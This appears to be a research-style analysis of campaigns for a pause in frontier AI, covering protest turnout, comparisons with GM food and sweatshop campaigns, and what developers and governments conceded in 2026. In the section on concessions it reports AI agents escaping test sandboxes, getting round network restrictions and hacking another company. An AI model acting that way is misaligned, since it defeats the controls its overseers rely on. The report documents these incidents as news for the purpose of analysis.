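The score runs from −1, for a company that fights every proposal, to 1, for a company that agrees to all of them. A company that receives five proposals, agrees to three, fights one and puts one to a vote scores 3 × (3 − 1)/5², or 0.24.

Companies that faced more boycotts and proposals were more likely to set up a board committee on social responsibility or to start publishing a report on the subject. McDonnell and colleagues regard these as measures to protect a company's image. They then compared 121 cases of adoption with similar companies that had not taken the same step. The adopters became more receptive relative to the others, and the difference remained four years later.

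The result is less encouraging for activists than it first appears. Part of the difference arose because the comparison companies became less receptive. The researchers also found no matching rise in independent ratings of the adopters' social responsibility. They treat this as evidence that the committees and reports themselves, rather than a wider change in attitude, made companies more receptive. But it also means activists may have won more agreements from these companies without much change in the companies' behavior.

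If McDonnell and colleagues are right, protest against companies can slowly reduce the chance of failure, which DIMESim holds fixed. Activists whose demands a company always refuses may still make it more willing to listen to other activists a few years later. A forecaster who assumed a fixed rate of refusal would miss this.

The companies that resisted proposals most also faced the most boycotts and proposals. But they were larger and received more media coverage, which would attract activists anyway, so this pattern doesn't show that refusal attracts protest. The study covers 17 years but follows companies, not activists, so a company that faces a boycott every year may be facing a different group each time. McDonnell and colleagues also suggest, but did not test, that activists who work closely with a company's committee may become less radical.

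### Five developers and one demand

Suppose that each of five developers would agree to pause with probability 0.8, whatever the others did. That probability is much higher than the record of boycotts suggests. The probability that all five pause is then 0.8⁵, or about 0.33, and the probability that at least one pauses is 1 − 0.2⁵, or about 0.9997. How often supporters see the campaign as a failure therefore depends on how many developers they require to pause.

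| What a supporter counts as success | Chance of success | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| At least one developer pauses | 0.9997 | 0.0003 |
| At least three pause | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| At least four pause | 0.74 | 0.26 |
| All five pause | 0.33 | 0.67 |

A supporter who counts only a general halt as success sees failure in two rounds out of three, while one who counts any concession sees it in about one round in three thousand. The first rate is above the roughly 55 per cent at which latent radicals take over in DIMESim when failure is hard to contest. The same company decisions could therefore place one supporter in the simulation's harsh conditions and the other in its most favourable.

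For a supporter who needs all five developers to pause, small changes in each one's probability of agreeing have a large effect on the failure rate. That probability would have to be 0.85 to bring the failure rate down to 55 per cent, and 0.96 to bring it down to the 20 per cent of the friendly scenario. New competitors also make failure more likely, even if nobody changes their mind. With ten developers at 0.8 each, the chance that all of them pause is only 11 per cent.

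If each company conceded 25 per cent of the time, the rate in King's later study, at least one of five would concede 76 per cent of the time, but all five would do so only about once in a thousand attempts. Supporters can therefore usually find some encouragement, even when most companies refuse. Having several targets probably makes failure easier to contest, as having several campaigns does for animal rights activists, but it also makes success easier to doubt, because usually at least one company has refused. DIMESim allows for only the first effect, since its agents never reinterpret a success as a failure.

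### Pledges that depend on other pledges

Competing developers are unlikely to decide independently, because a company that pauses alone may fall behind the others. Each might promise to pause if all the others do. Suppose each of the five developers is willing to make this promise with probability 0.8, and they all pause as soon as all are willing. The table compares these conditional promises with independent decisions, and with a law that a government passes with probability 0.8 and can enforce on all five.

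| How the decision is made | All pause | Some pause | None pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each developer decides independently | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.0003 |
| Each pauses only if all the others do | 0.33 | 0 | 0.67 |
| One law binds all five | 0.80 | 0 | 0.20 |

If companies promise to pause only if all the others do, the chance of a general halt stays at 0.33, but there are no more partial pauses. The supporter who was satisfied with any pause now also sees failure two times in three, unless she counts the promises as a success. Supporters might well disagree about whether to count them, because a conditional promise is more than a refusal but still lets a company keep training new models without breaking its word.

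Even 0.33 is optimistic, because five willing companies may still all continue, and none breaks its promise as long as no other company pauses. To halt together, they need a common date, a shared definition of a pause and a way to check that the others have stopped. They may also need a government's permission, since competition law often restricts agreements between rivals to limit output.

A company that expects a rival to refuse can also make a conditional promise and appear willing to stop without expecting to have to. Outsiders cannot easily tell such a promise from a sincere one. Campaigners can test it by getting the same promise from every other company, but a single refusal prevents the test.

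Weaker conditions can produce a chain reaction. Suppose that one of five developers will pause unconditionally, a second will pause once one has, a third once two have, and so on. All five will then pause. If the first developer decides to wait for one other, none of them pauses, although the other four are as willing as before. A supporter who judged the campaign by its results would see a complete victory in the first case and a complete defeat in the second.

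A law avoids most of these problems because no company has to go first. It also applies to all five developers, so their responses no longer differ in a way that could divide the movement. With the numbers in the table, the chance of failure falls to 0.2, the value in DIMESim's friendly scenario. People who want a general halt therefore have good reason to direct their protests at governments, even if they are mainly angry at companies.

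### GM food in Europe

The campaign against GM food shows how protest can spread through an industry. Activists had questioned the technology's safety since the 1980s, but the public showed little interest until 1996. Between then and 1999, opposition rose from 46 to 65 per cent in France, from 51 to 81 per cent in Greece and from 33 to 51 per cent in Britain. Harrison attributes the change to hostile media coverage, more varied protest and several alarming events. These included the outbreak of mad cow disease and the cloning of Dolly the sheep, neither of which was related to GM food.

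Governments gave way before supermarkets did. In 1997 several European countries banned GM products that the European Union had approved. The supermarket chain Iceland dropped GM ingredients in March 1998, after the environmental group Friends of the Earth had pressured supermarkets with leaflets and media campaigns. The other major supermarkets followed by the spring of 1999. That June, five countries refused to approve any new GM products, starting an unofficial European moratorium that lasted until 2002.

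Most of the companies that conceded had not developed the technology. Monsanto, Syngenta and Aventis together held about half of the seed market, and Monsanto spent $5 million on a single European advertising campaign in 1998. Supermarkets had much less to lose, because GM ingredients saved them little money and shoppers saw no benefit in them. A chain could remove the ingredients with almost no competitive disadvantage, so the supermarket Iceland could do so without waiting for other chains to promise the same.

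The seed companies did change their position on regulation once countries began to set different rules. They supported common European rules, which turned out to be strict. A company may prefer one rule for everyone over a patchwork of bans. This is one way campaigners can turn partial victories into a general one.

It is hard to tell how long people kept protesting. The activist groups lasted from the 1980s into the moratorium, and some members destroyed experimental crops to make field trials more expensive. Trials in Europe fell from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002. But Harrison found no demonstrations of tens of thousands of people in the late 1990s, and he does not report how many early activists were still involved later. Small groups with wide public sympathy may have achieved this without a lasting mass movement. The results outlasted the campaign's peak, since by 2018 Europe grew less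 than 0.1 million hectares of GM crops a year, compared with more than 70 million in the United States.

Harrison spent 70 to 80 hours researching the GM history and surveyed six historians who specialise in it. He spent two to four hours on each of the other cases, which he covers in *Efficacy of AI Activism* (Harrison, 2023), so his account of GM food deserves more weight. He also discloses that he has taken part in AI protests.

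### Sweatshops

Campaigners against sweatshops (factories with very low pay and poor conditions) got a much slower response from companies. Activists accused the sportswear company Nike of using sweatshop labour from the 1970s to the 1990s. Its director of compliance said the company's first attitude was "we don't own the factories". McDonnell and colleagues date the change to the late 1990s, when there were protests at more than 40 universities with Nike contracts. In 1999 Nike adopted a code of conduct for its factories, and over the next five years it inspected them more than 600 times.

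The jeans maker Levi Strauss had adopted standards for its foreign suppliers in 1991, before Nike conceded. Nike's rivals followed less completely than the European supermarkets did, partly because better wages and regular inspections cost more than changing an ingredient. Governments also played a weaker part. In 1996 President Clinton's administration brought Nike, Reebok and other companies together with unions and human rights groups. The talks led to the Fair Labor Association, which monitors factories against a shared code, but membership is voluntary.

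Student activists disagreed with the companies about whether this was progress. Many thought the association gave companies too much influence, and they persuaded universities to support a separate monitor, the Worker Rights Consortium. The companies' main concession thus gave the students a reason to continue. In DIMESim, the students would have had to accept the concession as a success.

The campaign also lasted longer than the simulation would suggest, given how many refusals it met. McDonnell and colleagues report no decline in activism against Nike before it changed course, although the company had resisted for about two decades. Students were still campaigning against Nike in 2010, when they won money for workers who had lost their jobs at two factories in Honduras. By then, many of the students who campaigned in the 1990s must have left. New activists arrive at a university every year,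 so a campaign there can continue even if each person takes part only briefly.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

The GM campaign had an advantage that pause campaigners lack, because each national ban was useful by itself. French opponents of GM crops could keep them out of French fields whatever American farmers planted. But if one country stops the training of advanced AI, its people still face the risks from models trained elsewhere. Harrison thinks the United States could impose a temporary pause alone because of its control over computer hardware, but that a longer one may need an international agreement. Governments also see AI as much more important to national power than they saw GM crops.

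AI has no obvious equivalent of the supermarkets either. Businesses and public bodies that buy AI services could refuse to use newer models, but they would give up more than a supermarket that changed its ingredients. Harrison gives three reasons why boycotts are unlikely to stop AI development: developers were not working for short-term profit, people use AI in too many ways to avoid it easily, and many models are free. He supports the first by noting that OpenAI lost $540 million in 2022. But a company that loses money depends heavily on its investors, who can lose confidence too.

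One reader complained that the essay omitted most experts' view that Europe regulated GM crops too strictly. Harrison agreed that the rules were too strict. This matters for judging whether the protesters were right, but has little bearing on whether a campaign can influence an industry. When another reader suggested counting how often protest movements had turned out to be right, Harrison replied that many AI researchers are themselves protesting, whereas people working in biotechnology did not lead the opposition to GM crops. Allies inside AI companies could help, as the Google employees did, but he warns that disruptive protests might alienate them.

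Companies can act as DIMESim's authority when campaigners single one out, as the students did with Nike, or when a law or joint agreement gives supporters one result to judge. Premise 5 fails for a campaign that demands a general halt from competing developers and gets a different answer from each. Supporters then have to decide for themselves what counts as success, and their decision will probably depend on why they oppose AI. Those most afraid of AI are likely to see the most failures. An illustrator who objects to one company's use of her work gains something if that company stops, but someone who fears extinction gains much less from a single pause, because any other developer could still build the system she fears.

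## Campaigns against frontier AI since 2023

The campaigns against frontier AI are less than four years old. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter asking all AI labs to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Thousands of people signed, including Elon Musk and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, but signing took little effort. Street protest began that May, when Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI and a few people gathered outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. Several more groups have formed since, and not all of them want frontier development to stop.

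### Groups that want a halt

PauseAI wants a worldwide halt to the training of the most powerful general AI systems until developers know how to make them safe and the public can control them democratically. Under its proposal, an international agency would decide when training could resume. The group was active in several countries early on. *Tomorrow the largest AI safety protest ever* announced protests in seven places in six countries for 21 October 2023, and in May 2024 supporters protested in thirteen countries before an AI summit in Seoul. According to *One year of PauseAI UK*, a progress report by the British branch's organiser, the British, French and German branches belong to a federation, while PauseAI US is fully independent.

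PauseAI has made the same demand of different authorities. In February 2026 its British branch asked the heads of AI companies to support a pause publicly. In September and November the branch went to Downing Street instead. *PauseCon US* invited American volunteers to Washington in April to learn lobbying and meet their representatives in Congress.

Stop AI, formed in Oakland, California, in 2024, wants a ban on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people at most kinds of intellectual work. Its members have blocked the doors to OpenAI's offices. Stop the AI Race held the September rally outside Dreamforce, a conference run by the software company Salesforce, and one of its organisers spoke at the October rally outside OpenAI.

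Irreplaceable, which organised the October walkout, launched only in August 2026. KQED reports that its founders include climate activists and leaders of civil rights organisations and national trade unions. They want Congress to regulate AI and say they aim to "give voice to anxiety and anger about AI", which covers much more than fear of extinction.

### Groups with other complaints

Many people who protest against AI object mainly to what it is already doing. Harry Atkinson, a former film story editor, and Frieda Lurken, who helped start the climate group Extinction Rebellion, set up Pull the Plug in Britain in late 2025. They want legally binding citizens' assemblies to decide how companies may develop AI, according to *'Scream if you want to move slower!'*, Transformer's report on Pull the Plug's joint march with PauseAI in London on 28 February 2026.

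The marchers passed the offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google. PauseAI's leaders spoke about extinction, but another speaker, Rachael Kent, who had won a class action against Apple over its app store, hardly mentioned AI. A picture-book author had spent six hours making a flag that called AI "the thief of everything". Lurken told Transformer that campaigners did not have to choose between present harms and future dangers. But a chant telling "techbros" to go back to the basement set off a long argument in PauseAI UK's group chat about whether the word helped their cause.

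Opponents of data centres have joined too. Global Action Plan coordinated demonstrations against data centres around Britain on the weekend of the February march. Pull the Plug and Extinction Rebellion organised a second London march for 5 December. Royle (2026), in *Hundreds march against the machines in demonstration against Big Tech*, reports that 35 people came by coach from north Devon, where XLinks wants to build a huge data centre. A local farmer worried about how much water it would need in a drought. Other marchers were fighting a data centre on the site of an old brewery in east London.

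American campaigners have formed similar alliances. Some placards outside OpenAI's office in October read "Water For People, Not Data Centers". Irreplaceable says its supporters refuse to give up careers, backyards, privacy or lives for AI profits. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) has an even wider range of backers, including the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the American Federation of Teachers, the Congress of Christian Leaders and PauseAI.

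These allies do not all want a pause. The invitation to the December march, Pull the Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, asks for "greater democratic oversight and regulation" and does not mention a pause. Fight for the Future's *don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026) calls for strict regulation that would also hold companies accountable for harm they have already done. Such a law could satisfy many of the December marchers without meeting PauseAI's demand. The Devon campaigners could win without a new law if XLinks dropped its plans, and some of them might then stop marching.

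### Counting the marchers

Estimates of the February crowd differ widely. Transformer put it at 300 at its peak, and PauseAI (2026) claimed more than 300 in its press release. Pull the Plug counted 500 over the whole day, including people at the discussion afterwards. In Extinction Rebellion UK's *MARCH AGAINST THE MACHINES* (2026), a volunteer recalled marching with "thousands" of others, which is very hard to believe because the organisers claimed a few hundred.

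The figure of around 1,000 for PauseAI's November march is also doubtful. Mills, who gives it, does not say who did the counting. In *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi*, the Turkish news agency Anadolu reports only that hundreds walked from the BBC's headquarters to Downing Street. The estimate of "hundreds" for the December march comes from Mills and from Royle, whose newspaper, Socialist Worker, belongs to a party that supports the protests.

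| Date | Place and organiser | Target and demand | Turnout and who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Online; Future of Life Institute | AI labs; a six-month pause | Thousands of signatures on the published letter |
| 2023 | London; PauseAI UK | Google DeepMind; a pause | Two, as one of them told Foot |
| Summer 2025 | London; PauseAI | Google DeepMind; keep its safety commitments | A few dozen: Transformer |
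| September 2025 | San Francisco and London; individual hunger strikers | Anthropic and Google DeepMind; stop, or agree to stop if rivals do | Three, who gave their names |
| 28 February 2026 | London; PauseAI, Pull the Plug and others | OpenAI, Meta and Google; public support for a pause | 300 at the peak: Transformer. More than 300: PauseAI. 500 over the day: Pull the Plug |
| 15 September 2026 | London; PauseAI UK | British government; stop companies developing the next generation of AI | Foot gives no number |
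| 17 September 2026 | San Francisco; Stop the AI Race | AI companies; stop the race | About two dozen: Torrez |
| 20 October 2026 | 50 US cities and campuses; Irreplaceable | Congress and AI companies; a freeze | About two dozen at OpenAI's office: KQED |
| 21 November 2026 | London; PauseAI | British government; a moratorium | Hundreds: Anadolu Agency. Around 1,000: Mills |
| 5 December 2026 | London; Pull the Plug and Extinction Rebellion | British government; regulation and democratic oversight | Hundreds: Royle and Mills |

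PauseAI's London protests have grown. *One year of PauseAI UK* estimates that attendance doubles about every seven months. At that rate, attendance would grow from 300 in February to roughly 700 by 21 November, which is consistent with either report of the November march. The organisers imagine a march of a million people after a serious AI accident. At the same rate, growing from 1,000 to a million would take nearly six years. That is far too slow for campaigners who fear extinction before then, and they are counting on the accident to speed up growth.

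Turnout in San Francisco showed no similar growth, with about two dozen people attending in both September and October. If every site in the October walkout had drawn that many, about 1,200 people would have taken part nationwide. But the rally outside OpenAI was on a Tuesday and may not have been typical, so the national total could have been much higher or lower.

Sign-ups have grown much faster than turnout. Foot said that tens of thousands of people signed up in September after Jacob Coxon's warning. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, points out that others had already given much the same warning but drew less attention. Even if only 20,000 people signed up, a crowd of 1,000 in November would equal 5 per cent of them, and some of the marchers must have joined earlier. Many who signed up probably live too far from London to march there.

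The number of signatures also depends heavily on who asks for them. In February 2026 PauseAI Global (2026) celebrated reaching 1,000 signatures on a petition to an AI summit in India. A few months earlier, 108,738 people had signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, according to PauseAI's *We screened an AI safety documentary in Parliament*. The demands were similar, but Prince Harry and the actor Stephen Fry had signed the statement. Neither number is strong evidence of how many people would march.

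### Small or manufactured

In *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots*, Eastman (2026) puts "protests" in quotation marks when describing events in San Francisco, at OpenAI's office in Bellevue and in Poland. Foot reports another suspicion, that the warnings of extinction are a marketing ploy. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, replied that he understood why people might think so and wished it were a hoax, but that many leading scientists agree about the risk.

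Some people who join the marches make similar complaints. *Pull the Plug/Pause AI Protest in London Thoughts*, a participant's account of the February march, objects that speakers hyped AI by describing it as a transformative technology. Evan Greer, the director of Fight for the Future, takes a middle position. She doesn't trust the companies' leaders, but thinks people should believe them when they say their technology is dangerous.

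Critics are right that the protests are small, but their charge that the protests are manufactured is much weaker. Transformer described the February crowd as tiny compared with those that other causes have brought to London. PauseAI does depend on donors, and it announced in its newsletter that a grant from the Future of Life Institute had helped it advertise four paid jobs. But *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* puts PauseAI's total resources since 2023 at $600,000. Paid staff can organise a protest, but people still choose whether to attend, and a group with so little money could hardly have bought tens of thousands of sign-ups in a few days.

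Dependence on donors matters more for how long the campaigns will last. If a few funders lose interest, PauseAI could lose its staff even if its supporters remain as worried as before.

### Blockades, hunger strikes and a split

Few of the recorded actions have been radical, and most of the known radical ones involve Stop AI. Police have arrested some of its members for blocking OpenAI's doors, which counts as radical action even though the blockades are peaceful. In November 2025, during the trial of several members, the San Francisco Public Defender's Office had Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, served with a subpoena on stage at a public event.

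Even Stop AI, the group most willing to break the law, acted against a member it thought might turn violent. Late in 2025 one of its leaders said that a co-founder had punched him in a disagreement about the organisation. The group expelled the co-founder, who disappeared a few days later. Members feared that he might attack OpenAI and warned the company and the police, and OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices. No attack followed, and the man was still missing in July 2026.

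PauseAI and Pull the Plug rule out violence. *One year of PauseAI UK* refers to an "absolute commitment to non-violence", and Pull the Plug's *Let People Control AI* describes the group as a non-violent grassroots movement. *Reflections on PauseCon 2026*, by an attendee of a PauseAI conference, says PauseAI's strategy was more reasonable than the attendee had expected, and gives non-violence and the campaign for a treaty as examples.

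The hunger strikes of September 2025 are harder to classify. Guido Reichstadter of Stop AI refused food outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco, while Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet did the same outside Google DeepMind in London. Trazzi wanted DeepMind to promise to stop developing frontier AI if its competitors also stopped, a conditional pledge that is hard for outsiders to test. A hunger strike is usually legal, but few people would call it conventional protest. DIMESim has no intermediate category, so a modeller would have to choose one of the existing categories.

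Stop AI formed a year after PauseAI began its marches, but this does not show that failure radicalises protesters, because Stop AI's founders may have preferred blockades all along. To find out, a researcher would have to ask them what they had tried before and why they changed. PauseAI's lawful protests also kept growing after Stop AI appeared, so there is no sign that supporters in general had given up on marching.

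### What has lasted so far

PauseAI has survived for three and a half years despite serious funding problems. In late 2024 its American branch had only enough money to last until the end of the year, yet it was still active in 2026. When the British branch published its progress report, it cost about £100,000 a year to run and had no guaranteed funding after June 2026. According to an update soon afterwards, individuals had given about £5,000. The branch still protested at Downing Street that September and marched there again in November.

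PauseAI has also expanded. In 2025 it reported over 600 members and chapters in 13 countries, and it later claimed thousands of supporters and volunteers in more than 15 countries. "Supporter" is a looser category than "member", so the two figures don't show how fast it grew. The other groups are harder to judge. Stop AI has lasted through trials and the loss of a co-founder, but Pull the Plug is about a year old, and Irreplaceable had existed for less than four months by the December march.

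Lack of money could still end some of these groups. Gates (2026) argues in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, a roundup of grassroots groups, that they have received very little funding compared with other work on AI safety, and that groups short of money may hold back from ambitious plans. Gates founded one such group, Humans in Control, so is not a neutral judge of whether they deserve more.

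The demand for a pause is slightly older than PauseAI. The six months named in the 2023 letter passed without a pause, but campaigners kept asking for one, now without a time limit. *One year of PauseAI UK* argues that having the demand in the group's name protects the group from the temptation to ask for something easier. News reports still weaken the demand. Foot wrote that PauseAI wanted the government to stop companies developing the next generation of AI, while IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026) reported a demand for stronger safeguards at a Downing Street protest the same week. People who joined after reading only the second version may be satisfied with much less than a pause.

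The wider movement against AI has grown more than the campaign for a pause because it takes in people with many different grievances. In early March 2026, a week after the London march, Americans protested against OpenAI's work for the military. Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine* describes this as part of a nationwide wave of demonstrations. This variety may help the movement survive, since a defeat over model training need not discourage people fighting a data centre. But a forecaster who counts every protest about AI could miss a collapse in support for a pause.

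Individual persistence, the outcome DIMESim predicts, is the hardest to judge. The clearest example is Miller, who was one of the two protesters in 2023 and was running the branch three years later. But a leader is hardly a typical supporter, and many of the others are new. In September 2026 Miller told Foot that "huge numbers of people" were joining for the first time, and many of his members had never campaigned for anything before.

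*One year of PauseAI UK* credits the group's social events with keeping people involved "for months and years", which fits the evidence that friendship held together the old suffragists and the Plowshares activists. But it gives no figures for how many people stay, and nobody seems to have published any. Organisers could roughly estimate the number by comparing the names on their registration lists. This would miss people who never register, of whom there may be many, since PauseAI's event page for the February march at one point listed only 92 people as going.

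Growth in turnout does not show how many earlier protesters returned. If 300 people marched in February and 1,000 in November, the February marchers made up at most 30 per cent of the later crowd. A crowd of 1,000 could have included 200 of them, meaning that two thirds had returned after nine months, or only 20.

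## What developers and governments have conceded

DIMESim requires a success or failure signal at every step. The sixth premise is that an observer can supply these signals from how developers and governments respond to AI campaigns. For more than three years, there were few responses. The 2023 open letter did not lead to a pause, and the Bletchley Declaration that autumn did not slow any developer. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company. Most of the responses came in the months after that.

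### What company leaders accept

In February 2026 the marchers in London asked the heads of AI companies to support a pause publicly. On 12 September Amodei, the head of Anthropic, came closer to doing so than any of them had before. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he argued for slowing down because AI had started to speed up its own development and because the agents in the Hugging Face attack had acted like a fanatical collective. He feared that a more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet within six to twelve months.

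But Amodei did not endorse a pause. Pacing, he writes, "does not mean halting model training". It means companies take enough time to make their models safe and outside evaluators confirm it. He also thinks a pause "made little sense" in 2023, because the models then were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. His plan has three steps: each company gives evaluators the kind of access its employees have, companies in democracies agree on limits to the rate of progress, and governments seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step, which it could take alone.

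Other company leaders quickly agreed. Two days after the essay, Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, described the idea of a global slowdown as gaining traction. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk responded favourably. Karpf objects to letting the industry police itself, and points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors at the time and preparing to sell shares to the public. A campaigner who shares his suspicion might see the essay as a leading company's attempt to set the rules rather than as a concession.

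On 30 November both companies went further. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes a law with five elements, including "speed limits" to keep AI from taking over its own development completely. He calls pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first, but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

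In late November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for industry-wide limits (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). He suggested measuring models by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. A week later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on how far AI may exceed human abilities and prove their safeguards are good enough before passing each threshold. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), they did not say where the first threshold should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they still call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

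### What the companies did

OpenAI has twice stopped some of its training. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported on 18 August that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the sealed environment where developers test models. ABC News (2026) limited the claim to "some" training in its headline, *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack*.

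*OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the upgrades OpenAI made after the Hugging Face attack proved insufficient. On 20 September another agent got round the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Five days later OpenAI announced that it had stopped training and evaluating its newest generation of models. According to the Chinese newspaper report *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (北京商报, 2026), ChatGPT and OpenAI's services for developers carried on as normal, and the company abandoned the training run in which the escape had happened, but it planned to start a new one and said it might pause again.

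A company had temporarily done roughly what protesters outside its offices had been demanding. But it chose when to start and stop, and no rival had to join in. OpenAI later said that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost".

Anthropic took smaller steps after its own models reached outside systems during tests. According to 北京商报, it moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work and suspended non-essential training. Amodei says it has also kept its September promise and begun working with embedded evaluators. Campaigners have some reason to wait and see whether such promises last, since PauseAI protested in 2025 to ask Google DeepMind to keep safety commitments it had already made.

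Developers kept releasing new models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 the same month. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, noted in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) that Google's 18 November model was its fourth in seven weeks. Someone who had walked out in October to demand a freeze would have seen these releases as refusals of that demand.

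Anthropic and OpenAI had not publicly released their strongest models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published on 24 November, drew on more than two dozen sources who described a debate inside both companies. According to these sources, many employees no longer believed that the most powerful internal models could be released safely, and some thought the companies should stop training new ones. Neither company promised to stop, but OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that the company might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage, and that it had delayed training a recent model to improve security.

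One option under discussion was to keep future frontier models for internal use. Supporters who judge the campaign by product launches might then think they had won while training continued in private.

### What governments did

Most of the responses in Washington have been voluntary. In May 2026 the US government announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let officials evaluate new models before release. The Star's *US to assess new AI models before their release* (2026) calls this a shift from the Trump administration's earlier hands-off approach, though the agreements built on ones made under President Biden. In June Trump ordered officials to draw up a framework for voluntary reviews. They finished it by August, but the White House would not say whether it would publish the framework, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*.

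On 29 September the heads of six AI companies met Trump and signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It creates no new legal requirements, though Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Amodei, who signed it, called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the job as done.

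Congress has not passed a pause. In early September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI development. It is the official proposal closest to the campaigners' demand, and Irreplaceable links to it from its walkout page. Anthropic had a much milder bill in circulation. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that Anthropic's bill would let the government block a model only if it convinced a court that a catastrophe was imminent. The bill would also have overridden some state laws.

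Two official bodies have used legal powers against developers. One is the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law. It confirmed in mid-October that it had sent subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI. According to CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026), the agency reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents and safeguards. A subpoena compels a company to hand over information but does not stop it from training models.

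California sued OpenAI on 16 November. Attorney General Rob Bonta argues that the company knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards and is therefore a "public nuisance" under state law. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. OpenAI replied that he was singling it out for a problem that every major developer had identified. A judgment against OpenAI would not bind those other developers.

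The United States and China have talked about AI without agreeing to slow it down. In September they announced a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. In November Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen and said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails". Thorbecke (2026) notes in *The AI arms race has a new front* that Trump gave no details. The US Treasury Secretary said the two leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks.

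Opponents of data centres want a moratorium on construction, which governments could grant more easily. Trump instead backed more data centres when he announced the accord, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). A local moratorium would be hard to score as a concession. It would bind whoever wanted to build there, such as XLinks in Devon, which is not a frontier developer, and a frontier developer could rent computing power elsewhere.

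### Whether protest contributed

PauseAI has been protesting since May 2023, so nearly all of these responses came after some protest. That order of events alone is very weak evidence that protest caused them. The people responsible for the responses usually gave another reason, and in several cases the timing supports that reason.

| Response | Reason given or reported | Evidence that protest contributed |
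|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pauses, August and September | Models escaped from test environments | None; the second pause came five days after an escape |
| Amodei's first essay, 12 September | Faster progress and the Hugging Face attack | None; it came four days after a researcher resigned in public |
| White House accord, 29 September | A run of safety failures | None; protests in London and San Francisco came two weeks earlier |
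| FTC subpoenas, October | Possible harm to consumers | None; the inquiry began in the summer |
| California's suit, 16 November | The Hugging Face attack | None; the state's investigation began after the attack |
| OpenAI's proposed limits, 30 November | Keeping people in control | None; PauseAI marched in London nine days earlier |

*California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports how the state's investigation began. Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes a New York Times report that mentions Jacob Coxon's resignation alongside Amodei's essay. This does not prove that Coxon's warning prompted Amodei to write the essay, but it is a more immediate possible cause than a march held more than six months earlier.

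The timing of a government statement can make it look like a response to a protest when it isn't. On 15 September, while PauseAI was protesting at Downing Street, the deputy prime minister, Louise Haigh, said that the government needed to "heed the warnings". Foot reports that Haigh was speaking at a trade union congress in Brighton, and that she meant warnings from people "at the forefront" of developing the technology.

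In the autumn, the authorities seem to have influenced the movement more than it influenced them. OpenAI's first pause and Amodei's essay both came before the large protests of October and November, so those protests cannot have caused them. Irreplaceable then quoted Amodei and Altman to recruit people for its walkout, and PauseAI's sign-ups surged after Coxon's warning. These statements helped bring in new members, an effect that DIMESim leaves out because its authority's signals affect only people who already belong to the movement.

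Protest could still have worked indirectly. Years of campaigning may have made the idea of a pause familiar to company staff, who then pressed their managers, or to officials looking for a popular cause. The best evidence of outside pressure concerns Anthropic's bill. After safety advocates criticised it, Anthropic said that the bill's wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. But Anthropic was responding to specialists' published criticism rather than to street protests.

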